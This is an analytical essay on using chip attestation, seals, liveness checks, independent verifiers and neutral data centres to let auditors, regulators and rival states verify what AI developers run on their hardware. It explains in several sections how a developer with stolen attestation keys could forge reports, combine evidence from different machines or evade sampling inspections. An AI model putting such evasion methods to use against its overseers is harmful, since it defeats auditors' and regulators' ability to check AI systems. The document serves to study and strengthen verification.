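Replacing accelerators would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Petrie and Aarne expect built-in flexHEG to displace older accelerators in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, this would happen between the end of 2028 and early 2033. They wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, before developers finish the large data centres now under construction, and only the versions added to existing accelerators could come close to that date.

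## Can the party that holds the hardware forge the evidence?

An auditor can trust a signed report only while the private key stays inside the chip. A developer with its own data centre has thousands of these chips, and the staff, tools and time to try to extract their keys. Whether it can forge reports depends on how well each chip protects its key from the chip's owner.

### Who is suspected of what

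Chip makers developed confidential computing for cloud customers, who worry about the cloud company's software and administrators. These customers assume nobody at the data centre will open the server and tamper with it. Encrypting the memory defeats some simple physical attacks, but Intel and AMD exclude active hardware tampering from their threat models, and NVIDIA has a similar exclusion.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, but a regulator has to consider that the user may be the attacker.

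| Relying party | Chip maker | Host software | People with physical access | Workload owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer checking her own virtual machine | Trusted | Suspected | Trusted | Herself |
| User or auditor of a developer that rents machines | Trusted | Suspected | Trusted, if the cloud company is independent of the developer | Suspected |
| Auditor of a developer with its own data centre | Trusted | Suspected | Suspected | Suspected |
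| State checking a rival state | Perhaps suspected | Suspected | Suspected | Suspected |

The answer also depends on how much the suspected party would spend and how much it fears being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale with three levels. Attackers at the lowest level spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. Those at the middle level spend substantial amounts but still want to stay hidden, and those at the highest spend a great deal and don't care who finds out. A company that would lose its licence if caught probably belongs at one of the lower two levels, while a state that has decided to break a treaty may belong at the highest.

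### What a stolen key can do

Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from current server processors, using equipment that Imamura says costs under $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) treat such physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD planned no mitigation.

After earlier attacks of this kind, Intel advised relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. That advice is reasonable for a customer choosing between cloud companies, but an auditor can't choose where the developer keeps its servers.

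Suppose the developer has extracted the key from one of its own machines. When the auditor sends a fresh nonce, the developer uses an ordinary computer to write a report containing the nonce, the measurement of program A, the latest firmware versions and the hash of a public key whose matching private key it holds. It then signs the report with the extracted key. None of the checks described earlier would expose the forgery, because the signature is valid, the certificates lead to the manufacturer's root, and the auditor's connection appears to end inside a protected virtual machine.

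With the older, directed SEV, the workload owner could forge a launch measurement without touching a chip. Forging an undirected report is harder because it requires a stolen key, but it does more damage. Every verifier will accept the false report until the manufacturer revokes the key, including a regulator who receives it from an auditor acting in good faith.

SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because the attestation relies on a confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor.

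Keeping the developer away from the hardware may not always be enough to prevent forged evidence. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root attestation key from an older generation of AMD server processors using only software.

If reports identify the chip, the developer can use a stolen key to sign only as the chip it came from. If it has registered 1,000 machines and wants to use 100 of them for secret work, it needs the keys of those 100 to answer the auditor's challenges for them. If reports hide the chip's identity and can't be linked, the developer could use one key to answer for all 100. The identifiers that let a rival count a developer's machines therefore also make cheating harder.

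### Revocation

The researchers built a bot that issued false reports signed with a genuine Intel key. Intel says it has since updated its lists of revoked platform certificates, so the bot's reports should now fail verification. But the sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an old copy of the list and still accepted the reports. A verifier who rarely updates their copy would make the same mistake.

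This worked because the researchers announced what they had done. A developer that steals a key to deceive an auditor has reason to hide the theft, so the manufacturer may never learn that the key needs to be revoked.

Revocation also creates a problem for stored evidence. Suppose a regulator holds a report that was signed in March, and Intel revokes the signing key in October because it was stolen. If the theft happened in September, the report is genuine, provided that a trustworthy timestamp shows it existed in March. But usually only the thief knows when the key was stolen. The revocation list saved with the report in March will not include the key, so the regulator should also check the current list. If the key is on it, the regulator has to decide whether to discard every report signed with that key.

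Security updates are a separate remedy. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which operators install corrected components and relying parties use attestation to check for them. This helps only if the vendor issues a fix. Vendors sometimes fix flaws even when they consider the attacks out of scope. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes released in December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access. An auditor can insist that operators install those fixes, but can't count on the vendor to fix the next flaw.

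### Proving that a machine is in a known data centre

An auditor who can't trust the developer with the hardware might ask for proof that somebody else has it. *Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the processor's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip in the same server. Intel vouches for the processor, and the cloud company for the TPM.

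Asking for both pieces of evidence isn't enough, because they can come from different computers, just as a CPU report and a GPU report can. The developer could run program A on a server in its own workshop, where it can tamper with the hardware, and forward the TPM request to a second server rented from a reputable cloud company. If the two servers ran the same software, even their measurements would match.

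DCEA ties the two together. In its stricter version, the developer rents a whole server and installs its own host software, so the verifier trusts none of that software. The procedure is:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, a program that acts as a TPM for virtual machines. It records the results in the physical TPM.
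2. The virtual TPM creates a key pair (sk, pk). The physical TPM lets it use sk only while the recorded measurements match an approved state, and signs a hash of pk.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts the hash of pk in the data field of its own report.
4. The verifier checks the nonces and both certificate chains, confirms that the hashes agree, and compares the measurements that appear in both kinds of evidence.

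In simplified form, the verifier ends up with four linked signatures:

Sign(Intel-certified key; virtual machine's measurements, H(pk), nonce)

Sign(sk; start-up measurements, nonce)

Sign(physical TPM's key; H(pk))

Sign(cloud company's key; physical TPM's public key)

If the workshop server uses its own virtual TPM, the hash in its report won't match the key that signed the evidence from the rented server. The developer could change the rented server's host software to serve the workshop too, but then the measurements from step 1 would change and the physical TPM would not let the virtual TPM use sk.

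The measurements can't identify the machine, because identical software gives identical measurements on any server. The cloud company's certificate identifies the physical TPM, and the hash of pk links that TPM to the virtual machine.

### Whom the verifier still has to trust

The verifier has to trust Intel and the TPM's maker. He also has to trust the cloud company to keep attackers away from its servers and to certify only TPMs in its own buildings. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud company wouldn't tamper with its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This assumption is sensible for a company that hosts thousands of unrelated customers, but weaker for one that owns part of the developer. It fails completely if the developer owns the data centre, because the developer would then be certifying its own TPMs.

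A simpler version of DCEA works with ordinary rented virtual machines, where the cloud company runs the host software and controls the virtual TPM and its certificates. The verifier therefore has to trust the company's operations as well as its physical security.

The paper proves formally that a dishonest host can't make DCEA accept evidence combined from two machines. But the proof assumes nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. If the developer has extracted an Intel key from its workshop server, it could run program A honestly on the rented server, copy the hash of that server's pk into a forged Intel report, and combine this report with genuine TPM evidence. The four links above don't seem to prevent this. To catch it, the verifier would also have to check that the processor identified in the Intel report belongs to the cloud company. The paper mentions lists of a company's processors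 as another way to establish location, and describes Intel's ownership statements as complementary to DCEA.

### Tests of the method

The reported tests measured speed, with 500 runs of each operation.

| Step | Ordinary rented virtual machine | Whole server |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the TPM | 0.3 s (virtual) | 0.55 s (physical) |
| Report from the processor | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
| Comparison of measurements | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
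| Total, one after another | About 0.6 s | About 1.9 s |

*Proof of Cloud* gives only the first total, so its headline figure is for the simpler version. The first two steps can run at the same time, which would reduce the stricter version's total to about 1.3 seconds. Either delay is acceptable for a check made once per connection.

Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud companies in the paper's survey, only Google offered everything needed for both versions. The method also needs a record of what the virtual machine loads after launch, which Intel's TDX provides and AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't.

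DCEA checks a machine only when the verifier asks, so the verifier won't notice a later change to the firmware or hypervisor until the next check. Someone could also copy a virtual machine along with its virtual TPM's key, so that two machines share one identity. The paper suggests a public register of these keys, which would reveal duplicates.

### Statements of ownership and neutral hosts

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Intel draft submitted to the IETF, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The signer is the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, not Intel. A verifier compares the machine identifier in the statement with the one in the processor's report. Reports signed with a key stolen from a machine in the developer's workshop would then identify a machine that no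 cloud company has claimed. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also assumes that the attacker can open a genuine machine of his own but can't get at the trusted organisation's machines.

The statement is only as reliable as its signer, who may not be the owner. The draft also has no built-in way to revoke a single statement. It advises issuers to keep the validity period short, but Intel's tool sets it to five years by default. Suppose a cloud company signs a statement in June 2026 and sells the server in June 2028. The buyer could open the machine, extract its key and pass off its reports as the cloud company's for another three years. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset whenever ownership changes, because it gives the machine a new identifier, but this protection depends on the seller remembering to do the reset.

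Imamura proposes to avoid the problem by running the TEEs that build and examine a developer's secret source code on a neutral host, one with no reason to forge a certificate for the developer or to steal its code. Cloud companies are natural candidates, and often don't disclose where their data centres are. A developer can easily move such a small job to somebody else's servers. Moving a training run on thousands of accelerators is harder, and a developer that has built its own data centre for training is unlikely to agree to it.

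### Seals and inspections

If the machines stay with the developer, somebody has to protect them where they are. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish four degrees of protection:

- A tamper-proof device is one that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with.
- A tamper-resistant device costs more to attack than some attackers can afford, but not all.
- A tamper-evident device doesn't stop an attack, but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply.
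- A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

Some existing security modules delete their keys when someone opens them. An enclosure for AI hardware could use a fine mesh of wires that detects a break, or radio waves whose reflections change when something inside moves. These sensors need power, so an attacker might wait to open the device until it is switched off or in transit. One design avoids this by deriving the device's key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure changes those variations, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key.

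Engineers have developed much of this technology for smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI accelerator uses hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians also need to replace failed chips. False alarms could interrupt training runs if devices respond by deleting their keys. A data centre with 10,000 enclosures would have about three false alarms a day if each enclosure gave one every ten years.

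Tamper-evident seals avoid these interruptions, but they work only if someone inspects them. Suppose the seal on every opened machine shows the tampering. As with random nonces, an inspector who examines 30 of 1,000 machines will almost certainly catch a developer that has opened 100 of them. If the developer has opened only 10, the inspector has about a 74% chance of missing them all. Sampling therefore works well only against a developer that has to open many machines.

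However, a developer can sometimes evade a rule by compromising only a few machines. O'Gara and colleagues consider a rule that limits how many accelerators may be connected in one cluster. A developer could keep two permitted clusters and compromise a handful of devices to carry training results between them. An inspector looking for those devices would have to examine nearly every device.

An inspector also has to know what an untouched machine looks like. As chips become more complex, it gets harder for an attacker to find the part to change, but also harder for an inspector to find a malicious circuit added during manufacture.

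### Asking again and again

An auditor's computer can run a liveness check remotely by sending each registered chip a nonce every hour and requiring a signed reply. A valid reply shows that something holding the chip's key was working at that hour. If the developer has to switch a machine off to open it, the auditor can use the missing replies to decide where to inspect first. Machines also stop replying when they break down, so the auditor will often find only an ordinary repair.

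The time an answer takes also limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

If a server in a known place receives the answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Real connections are slower and less direct, so verifiers often use a more precise estimate based on typical internet delays. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator with an unusually fast private connection could then make a chip appear closer than it is. The formula above avoids this weakness but gives a much larger area. An operator who delays answers gains little, because a regulator can treat a slow answer as a failure.

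Neither check helps once the developer has copied the key. A small computer in the right building can use the copy to answer every nonce on time while the real chip is somewhere else or running another program. O'Gara and colleagues therefore say this method works only if the chip's owner can't read its key. Liveness checks also require an outside connection, but some developers want to disconnect their most sensitive data centres from the internet.

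### How far present hardware falls short

O'Gara and colleagues concluded in a May 2025 report that the physical security of existing TEEs "is not designed to address threats from untrusted hardware operators or inspection-free operation". The report followed a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The attacks Intel and AMD acknowledged in October 2025 support this conclusion.

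They want researchers to test existing components again under the new threat model, because using a component for governance makes it a more attractive target and could make a successful attack more harmful. They suggest that a separate security chip that only stores keys and performs cryptographic operations might be easier to protect than a full TEE. But such a chip would sign whatever the rest of the machine gave it, so a false count of operations would get a valid signature. They also consider it safer for a chip to generate its own private key than for the manufacturer to make one, copy it in and delete the original. NVIDIA appears to use the second method for its GPUs' identity keys.

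Several layers of protection would make an attack harder, especially if opening one triggered the others. New generations of chips also help if each fixes the flaws of the last. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, which limits how long an attacker can benefit from a successful method. But these measures would take years to reach existing data centres, and developers keep buying chips without them.

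Until then, an auditor who suspects the operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's key. Two security chips from different makers make cheating harder, but a developer that holds the server has physical access to both. A power meter or network tap that someone else controls is more independent. With 100 stolen keys, a developer could sign reports that 100 accelerators were idle. If they were training a secret model at 700 watts each, the meter would show 70 kilowatts that the reports didn't account for. But the developer could instead sign reports assigning those accelerators to its declared run, and the auditor would again have to judge how much computation that run needed.

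## Which arrangement suits an auditor, and which a regulator?

A genuine attestation report helps outsiders only if they can get it, read it and later use it against someone who disputes it. Whether they can depends partly on cryptography and partly on what the developer has agreed to or the law requires. The table compares six arrangements, assuming the chips' keys have stayed secret.

| Arrangement | Who can verify the evidence? | What stays secret? | Does the finding survive a dispute? | What must the developer agree to? |
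|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner vouches for its own directed check | Only the developer | Everything | No, it is the developer's word | To make a statement |
| The auditor becomes the workload owner for the test | The auditor | The auditor's questions, but perhaps not the model | Only if people believe the auditor | To run the auditor's program with its model |
| The chip signs reports, and only the auditor sees them | The auditor, and anyone who receives the reports later | The reports, from everyone else | Yes, if somebody keeps the reports and may show them | To register its machines, answer random challenges and open its source code |
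| An independent verifier signs findings | The verifier checks the reports, and anyone can check its signature | The reports, from everyone but the verifier | Yes, among people who trust the verifier | To accept a policy it doesn't control |
| Reports go into a public log | Everyone | Source code and weights, but not measurements | Yes, and the log helps to date them | To publish |
| Checks run in a neutral data centre | All parties, on computers they have inspected together | The developer's data and the inspectors' tests | Yes, even between rivals, if the centre stays secure | To submit to inspection, record its work and send data to the centre |

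### When only one party can check

Suppose the developer launches program A under the older SEV, compares the measurement with the one it expected, and writes to the auditor that they matched. The auditor can file the letter as a statement by management, which may have legal consequences if it is false, but with only the letter he can't check anything about the machine.

Users who worry only about a dishonest cloud company lose little by relying on the developer's check, but an auditor investigating the developer can't rely on it.

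The auditor can instead become the workload owner for the length of a test. He generates the TIK himself and keeps his test questions on an encrypted disk, so the developer can't forge the measurement or read the questions.

But this exposes the developer, which would have to load the model's weights for the test into a virtual machine that the auditor controls and whose disk the developer can't inspect. The developer could instead keep the model on its own server and let the auditor's program send questions there, but then the measurement would cover only that program, not the model. Attestable Audits avoid this dilemma by letting both sides check the TEE before either uploads anything, which requires a report that both can verify.

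The auditor also gets no evidence that would convince a court, because he knew the TIK. The test shows only what ran during the test, and the developer can return to program B as soon as the auditor logs off.

An auditor who owns the workload on a current NVIDIA machine in confidential mode can both control the test and prove to others what ran, because that mode requires SEV-SNP or TDX, which produce signed reports.

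### When the chip signs for everyone

In the third arrangement in the table, the developer sends signed reports to the auditor over an encrypted channel, and the auditor promises not to pass them on without good cause. Rivals don't see the firmware versions or chip identifiers in the reports. If the developer later denies a finding, the auditor can give the reports to a court, which can check them without trusting the auditor.

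A badly drafted contract can remove most of this advantage. If the auditor may read reports only on the developer's premises and keep no copies, he will have seen convincing evidence that he can't show to anyone, just as with directed evidence. Designated-verifier signatures would have the same effect cryptographically, so an auditor who expects a dispute should refuse them.

A public log removes the dependence on any one auditor. It works well for a consumer service such as Apple's, where millions of phones need the same reference values and the company wants public scrutiny. Few other developers would accept it, because the reports would disclose information to rivals. A developer can publish less by logging only a hash of its reports, which proves they existed by a certain date without revealing their contents, but outsiders then can't check the reports until someone shows them the originals.

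One compromise is to have an independent verifier read the full reports and publish a signed finding, for example that all 1,000 registered machines ran an approved program on 3 March. Regulators, customers and foreign governments can all check the signature, but they have to trust that the verifier reached the finding honestly and competently.

### Who governs the verifier?

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) sets out what such a verifier owes the people who depend on it. The Consortium is an industry group whose members include chip makers and cloud companies. It divides responsibility among three roles:

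- The system operator owns or runs the hardware under the verifier, and is often a cloud company.
- The verifier service runs the checking software and answers for its security.
- The tenant writes the policy, including the measurements that count as good.

Attesters and relying parties trust the tenant directly, and the Confidential Computing Consortium notes that both typically belong to the same tenant. That makes sense for a company that checks its own rented machines, but it would be a serious mistake in an audit. If the developer is the tenant, it can add program B's measurement to the approved list, and an honest verifier will sign a finding that every machine passed. The auditor or the regulator should therefore be the tenant. The developer can submit the measurement of each new release, but someone else must approve it.

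The paper separates what a verifier "must" do from what it "should" do. The verifier must run the expected code, apply each tenant's latest policy, keep tenants isolated from one another, and replace its keys if someone may have stolen them. It must also keep tamper-evident logs of who approved each policy change and which policy it used for each decision.

Suppose a regulator asks in October about a finding from 3 March. The log shows that policy 41 was in force that day, that a named employee of the auditor approved it on 20 February, and that it accepted releases 11 and 12 of program A. If someone had added program B on 2 March and removed it on 4 March, the log would show both changes. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects the service to supply these records on demand, within agreed limits on how long it keeps them. It doesn't expect the service to publish them, so a regulator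 needs a right to demand the log.

The paper advises verifiers to let tenants bring their own keys for signing results, because the law in many places requires this for regulated customers. This is risky in an audit, because a tenant that keeps a copy of its key can sign any finding it likes. If the developer is the tenant, it could sign a document that looks like an independent finding, which would recreate the flaw of the shared secret. A regulator who doubts the auditor has the same problem when the auditor is the tenant, and would do better to insist that the key never leave the verifier's hardware.

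The Confidential Computing Consortium also warns customers about verifiers run by their own cloud company. If the company acts maliciously, the customer may lose the protection against it that confidential computing was meant to provide. The paper suggests using a separate verifier, spreading the job over several, or auditing the company's verifier continuously.

This matters for a proposal to have cloud companies check AI developers on governments' behalf. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted that cloud companies already hold billing and usage data, from which they could estimate how much computation a customer used and whether it was training a large model. Cloud companies couldn't then verify details such as the training data without access to the customer's code and data, but Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would close this gap.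 They also noted that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with companies that do. In those cases the verifier would be the developer itself or a close business partner.

A verifier can run inside a TEE and attest to its own code, so others need to trust its operator less. Someone must still review that code and check the attestation report, and everyone ultimately relies on a chip maker's key.

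### What the law requires now

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) comes closest to the audit in these examples. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes it as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit.

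The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each year they must hire an independent auditor to check whether they have complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

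The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. To protect its secrets, however, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove anything. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the audit report and sends it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. As DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Act does exempt any unredacted copies the two offices hold from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that the offices might sometimes have one.

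The Act's provisions on frameworks, audits and incident reports don't mention attestation. An auditor could still argue that attestation reports are "reasonably necessary" if the developer has promised in its framework which program will run. It would be harder to argue that the developer must set up a system to produce them.

California has so far regulated AI auditors instead of requiring audits. CIO Dive summarises two bills that the governor signed in 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's framework as voluntary and in force from 1 January. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of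 the registry bill, describes minimum standards for audits under other state statutes.

A July hearing paper, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), lists the provisions of the bill's June version, and attestation isn't among them. That version had a commission write technical standards for auditors, so a similar body could add attestation later. It also made poor documentation a ground for removing an auditor from the register, and an auditor who relied on directed evidence would have little to document except his own notes. The signed law put the work under a different state agency, so other details may have changed too.

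The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives its regulator stronger powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface, the source code or other suitable technical means. Those means might include attestation reports, but the provision doesn't name them.

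In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training computation, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures.

### An annual audit under contract

Suppose a large developer has promised in its safety framework that program A, which records dangerous requests, will handle every request from the public. The developer rents 1,000 SEV-SNP machines from an independent cloud company. An auditor has to report on the year 2028.

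Signed reports that only he sees suit this job best. The developer can accept them because they don't publish its firmware versions or the size of its fleet, and he can still defend his findings. The contract should provide for the following:

1. The developer registers the chip identifiers of all machines that serve the public, and reports every replacement.
2. The auditor reads the source code of each release on the developer's premises, builds it there and writes down the measurement.
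3. Every day, at a time the developer can't predict, his computer sends fresh nonces to 30 registered machines chosen at random. It counts a late answer as a failure until the developer explains it.
4. His computer also connects to the public service as an ordinary user, from several places, and checks that the connection ends inside a registered machine.
5. He stores a hash of every report and has a time-stamping authority sign the day's hashes.
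6. The developer stores the reports themselves, with their certificates and revocation lists.

The daily challenges matter more than the visit. If he examined the machines on one random day, and the developer ran program B for one week of the year, the chance that he came in that week would be 7/366, or about 2%. With 30 challenges a day, a developer that ran B on 100 machines for a week would face 210 challenges, each with a one in ten chance of hitting B. He would almost certainly catch it. If it ran B on a single machine for that week, he would miss it with probability

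0.97^7 ≈ 81%,

but that machine would serve only about one request in a thousand. The whole year takes about 11,000 challenges, all of which a computer can send.

Illinois allows restrictions that may stop an auditor from taking the reports away, but the auditor can probably negotiate permission to take their hashes. A hash reveals nothing useful to a rival, because every report includes a signature that the rival can't guess. If the developer later produces a different report for 3 March, its hash won't match the one the auditor stored.

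The auditor still needs somebody to keep the original attestation reports. Illinois requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years after that. If the auditor annexes the attestation reports to his audit report, the retention duty should cover them too. The Act requires him to describe his method and the nature of the information he reviewed, and the annex would fit with that description.

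The state would receive the redacted version, which might have the whole annex blacked out. If it doubted the auditor, it could ask the developer to release the attestation reports for a single disputed day. The developer might refuse, but a contract could require it to release them on request. The state could then check the chips' signatures itself.

The auditor should conclude only that the registered machines ran program A whenever he challenged them, since he can't rule out unregistered machines. He also depends on the cloud company to keep the developer away from the hardware. If the developer owned the data centre, the auditor would need seals, inspections or some other safeguard, and should state in his report which he had. Ansari describes a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for four levels of assurance in AI audits. Hardware attestation and short-notice inspections belong to the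 highest level, which the proposers consider not yet feasible. An annual audit under contract can use hardware attestation without claiming that level.

### A compelled inquiry

A regulator usually investigates after the fact and without the developer's goodwill. Suppose that in October 2029 a former employee tells the regulator that the developer used program B to serve the public in April. The regulator can compel the developer to hand over whatever records it has, but can't get a signed report from April if the chips didn't produce one then.

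If the machines used the older SEV, even a complete set of TIKs and launch records would prove nothing. Signed reports from April would help, but the developer could hand over only the favourable ones. The regulator therefore needs a record that it had to secure in April, before anybody knew there would be an inquiry.

A public log of hashes could provide one. Suppose the law required every registered machine to produce a report each hour, with a recent public timestamp in its data field. A thousand machines would produce 24,000 reports a day. The developer would combine them in a Merkle tree and publish only the root in the log, which would record the time of publication. Rivals could learn nothing from the root. The reports would take up around 10 gigabytes a year, which any developer can store.

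With such a record, the inquiry could go as follows:

1. The regulator orders the developer to preserve its reports, certificates and source code.
2. On the same day he sends a nonce to every registered machine, which shows what runs now and makes it harder to change.
3. He demands April's reports, recomputes the daily roots and compares them with the log.
4. He looks for machines that should have reported and didn't, and checks the signing keys against the current revocation lists.
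5. He compares the results with records that the developer doesn't control, such as the cloud company's bills.

Missing reports for 100 machines from 11 April to 25 April don't prove that the machines ran program B. But the developer has to explain the gap, and can't fill it now without changing roots it published in April.

An order to the cloud company might also produce current SEV-SNP reports without the developer's help, but not the GPUs' reports.

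An independent verifier would save a regulator work, but the regulator should treat the verifier's findings as a starting point. A regulator can demand the original reports, so it has little reason to rely on someone else's verdict about them. The verifier's records become more useful if the developer has lost the originals.

A regulator may have to reassure people too. Companies and civil-liberties groups may fear that an official who can inspect AI workloads will also read trade secrets and private conversations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a "neutral" facility designed mainly for rival states, but they suggest that a well-funded regulator could also build one, which industry and civil society would help to verify. The facility would check the data and release only the verdict, so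 the regulator could show that it had no means of leaking anything.

### An agreement between rival states

Suppose two states agree not to train models on certain data and to let each other check compliance. Each fears that the other will cheat or use the checks to spy. They have no common court, and neither would accept findings from the other's auditor.

Harack and colleagues call the ideal solution "verifiable confidential computing". Nobody else could tell what a state's computers did, but the state could later prove exactly and completely what they had done. The report says no existing system is known to achieve this. It describes how two data centres might come close, one in the inspected state and the other in neutral territory:

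1. Both states inspect the hardware in both data centres and then monitor it continuously.
2. The inspected state's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for everything it computes, including the code, the inputs and the outputs.
3. When a check is due, the inspected state sends the original data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. The inspecting state sends its secret tests there.
4. Computers in the neutral data centre confirm that the data match the commitments, and then run the tests.
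5. Both states receive the verdict, and the data centre verifiably deletes everything else.

A commitment can be as simple as

commitment = H(random number || data).

The inspected state reveals the random number only inside the neutral data centre. Until then, the inspecting state can't test guesses about the data against the commitment, whereas a rival can test them against an ordinary measurement. The inspected state can't find different data that give the same commitment.

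These commitments can come from attestation by the chips or from devices that hash the network traffic. Harack and colleagues suggest using both at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two systems with different roots of trust.

Neither state controls the neutral data centre alone. In normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. A gateway can enforce part of this by encrypting every output twice,

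ciphertext = E(first state's key; E(second state's key; output)),

so that a stolen copy is useless without both decryption keys. Each state might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacks the building. The host country could still seize the site by force, and several centres in different countries would reduce its leverage.

The two states could also move some of their AI training to such a centre, in addition to using it for checks. The data would then never have to leave the building for inspection, and there would be fewer other sites to watch. A state that left the agreement would risk losing the hardware it had placed there, which would give both a reason to stay.

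The proposal works only for rules that software can apply, which excludes any that call for human judgement. For rare disputes, Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors see the secrets and then live apart from most of society for a time. The scheme also can't fully check a model that uses the internet, because the model can send data out and bring data in. According to the report, construction could begin at once, but the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. A neutral data centre that leaked would be worse than none, because it would hold both states' secrets.

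States also have to choose who does the checking. In what Harack and colleagues call direct verification, a state or an international body examines another state's computers. In indirect verification, national regulators examine the computers in their own countries, and outsiders judge only whether each country has adopted and applied the agreed rules. Inspected states tend to prefer indirect verification because it exposes less. Undirected reports could make it easier for rival states to accept, because a foreign government could ask the national regulator for a sample of the reports and check the signatures itself. With directed evidence, the foreign government could see only the regulator's conclusions.

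### Whose key signs the evidence?

Every signed report in these arrangements leads back to a chip maker's root certificate, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. An auditor in Illinois can usually accept relying on them, because he has no reason to think a chip maker would help an AI developer deceive him. A rival of the United States has to consider what the American government could make them do.

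The danger depends on who is inspecting whom. Suppose China is checking an American data centre. If the chip maker certified a key held outside any genuine chip, the American side could use it to sign reports about training runs that never took place, and the signatures would pass China's checks. Now suppose the United States is checking a Chinese data centre full of American chips. China would worry that the chips leaked secrets, or that the maker revoked their certificates during a dispute and made truthful reports look false, rather than about forged reports in its own favour.

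Inspection can't currently verify every chip. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. A state could take a sample apart, but no known method can prove that the remaining chips are identical to it. Watching the chips being made would reveal trade secrets that the makers and their governments guard closely.

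Ansari reaches a similar view by considering the attacker. A state with a good laboratory can open a chip and alter it, but doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much. A hidden change made in the design or at the factory is the more serious threat from a state, because it would affect a whole production run.

States could reduce their dependence by requiring two kinds of evidence that no single government controls. A claim would count only if the accelerator's report matched a record from separate monitoring hardware. That hardware can use older, simpler chips, which both states could inspect or make together. However, either source could then block a true claim by failing or producing false evidence, so the agreement has to specify what happens when the two disagree.

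A state may also suspect that attestation is a first step toward broader control of its chips. Ansari groups remote attestation with licensing schemes in which an authority regularly renews a chip's permission to run, and the chip slows down or stops if the authority doesn't. Such schemes would give the few countries that make advanced chips power over everybody else's computers, and importing countries would probably object. Attestation as sold today proves what a chip is running and doesn't need a mechanism for slowing or stopping it. An agreement that used attestation would be easier to accept if it ruled out such a mechanism.

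### How soon could each arrangement work?

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related ways of governing AI by how close they are to use. Physical inspection is ready now. Remote attestation built on commercial TEEs is "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Attestation strong enough to resist a state that holds the hardware still requires research and development, as do most tools for treaties, including on-chip counters and proofs of training. For new on-chip mechanisms, the paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by about four more years before enough data centres have the new chips.

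These ratings are one person's reading of the published literature, and at least one relies on outdated information. The paper rates TEE attestation of AI workloads as needing research, partly because GPUs "do not yet support multi-GPU workloads" in confidential mode, but Asad and Grunseid ran such workloads on eight Blackwell GPUs in 2026. The rating is also inconsistent with a later part of the paper, which counts the same mechanism among those a domestic regulator could use now or soon.

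By this measure, the annual audit described above could start with hardware that cloud companies already rent out, at least for machines that serve the public. The compelled inquiry needs little new technology, but it does need a law that makes developers create and keep the records. The neutral data centre needs years of security work and two governments willing to build it.

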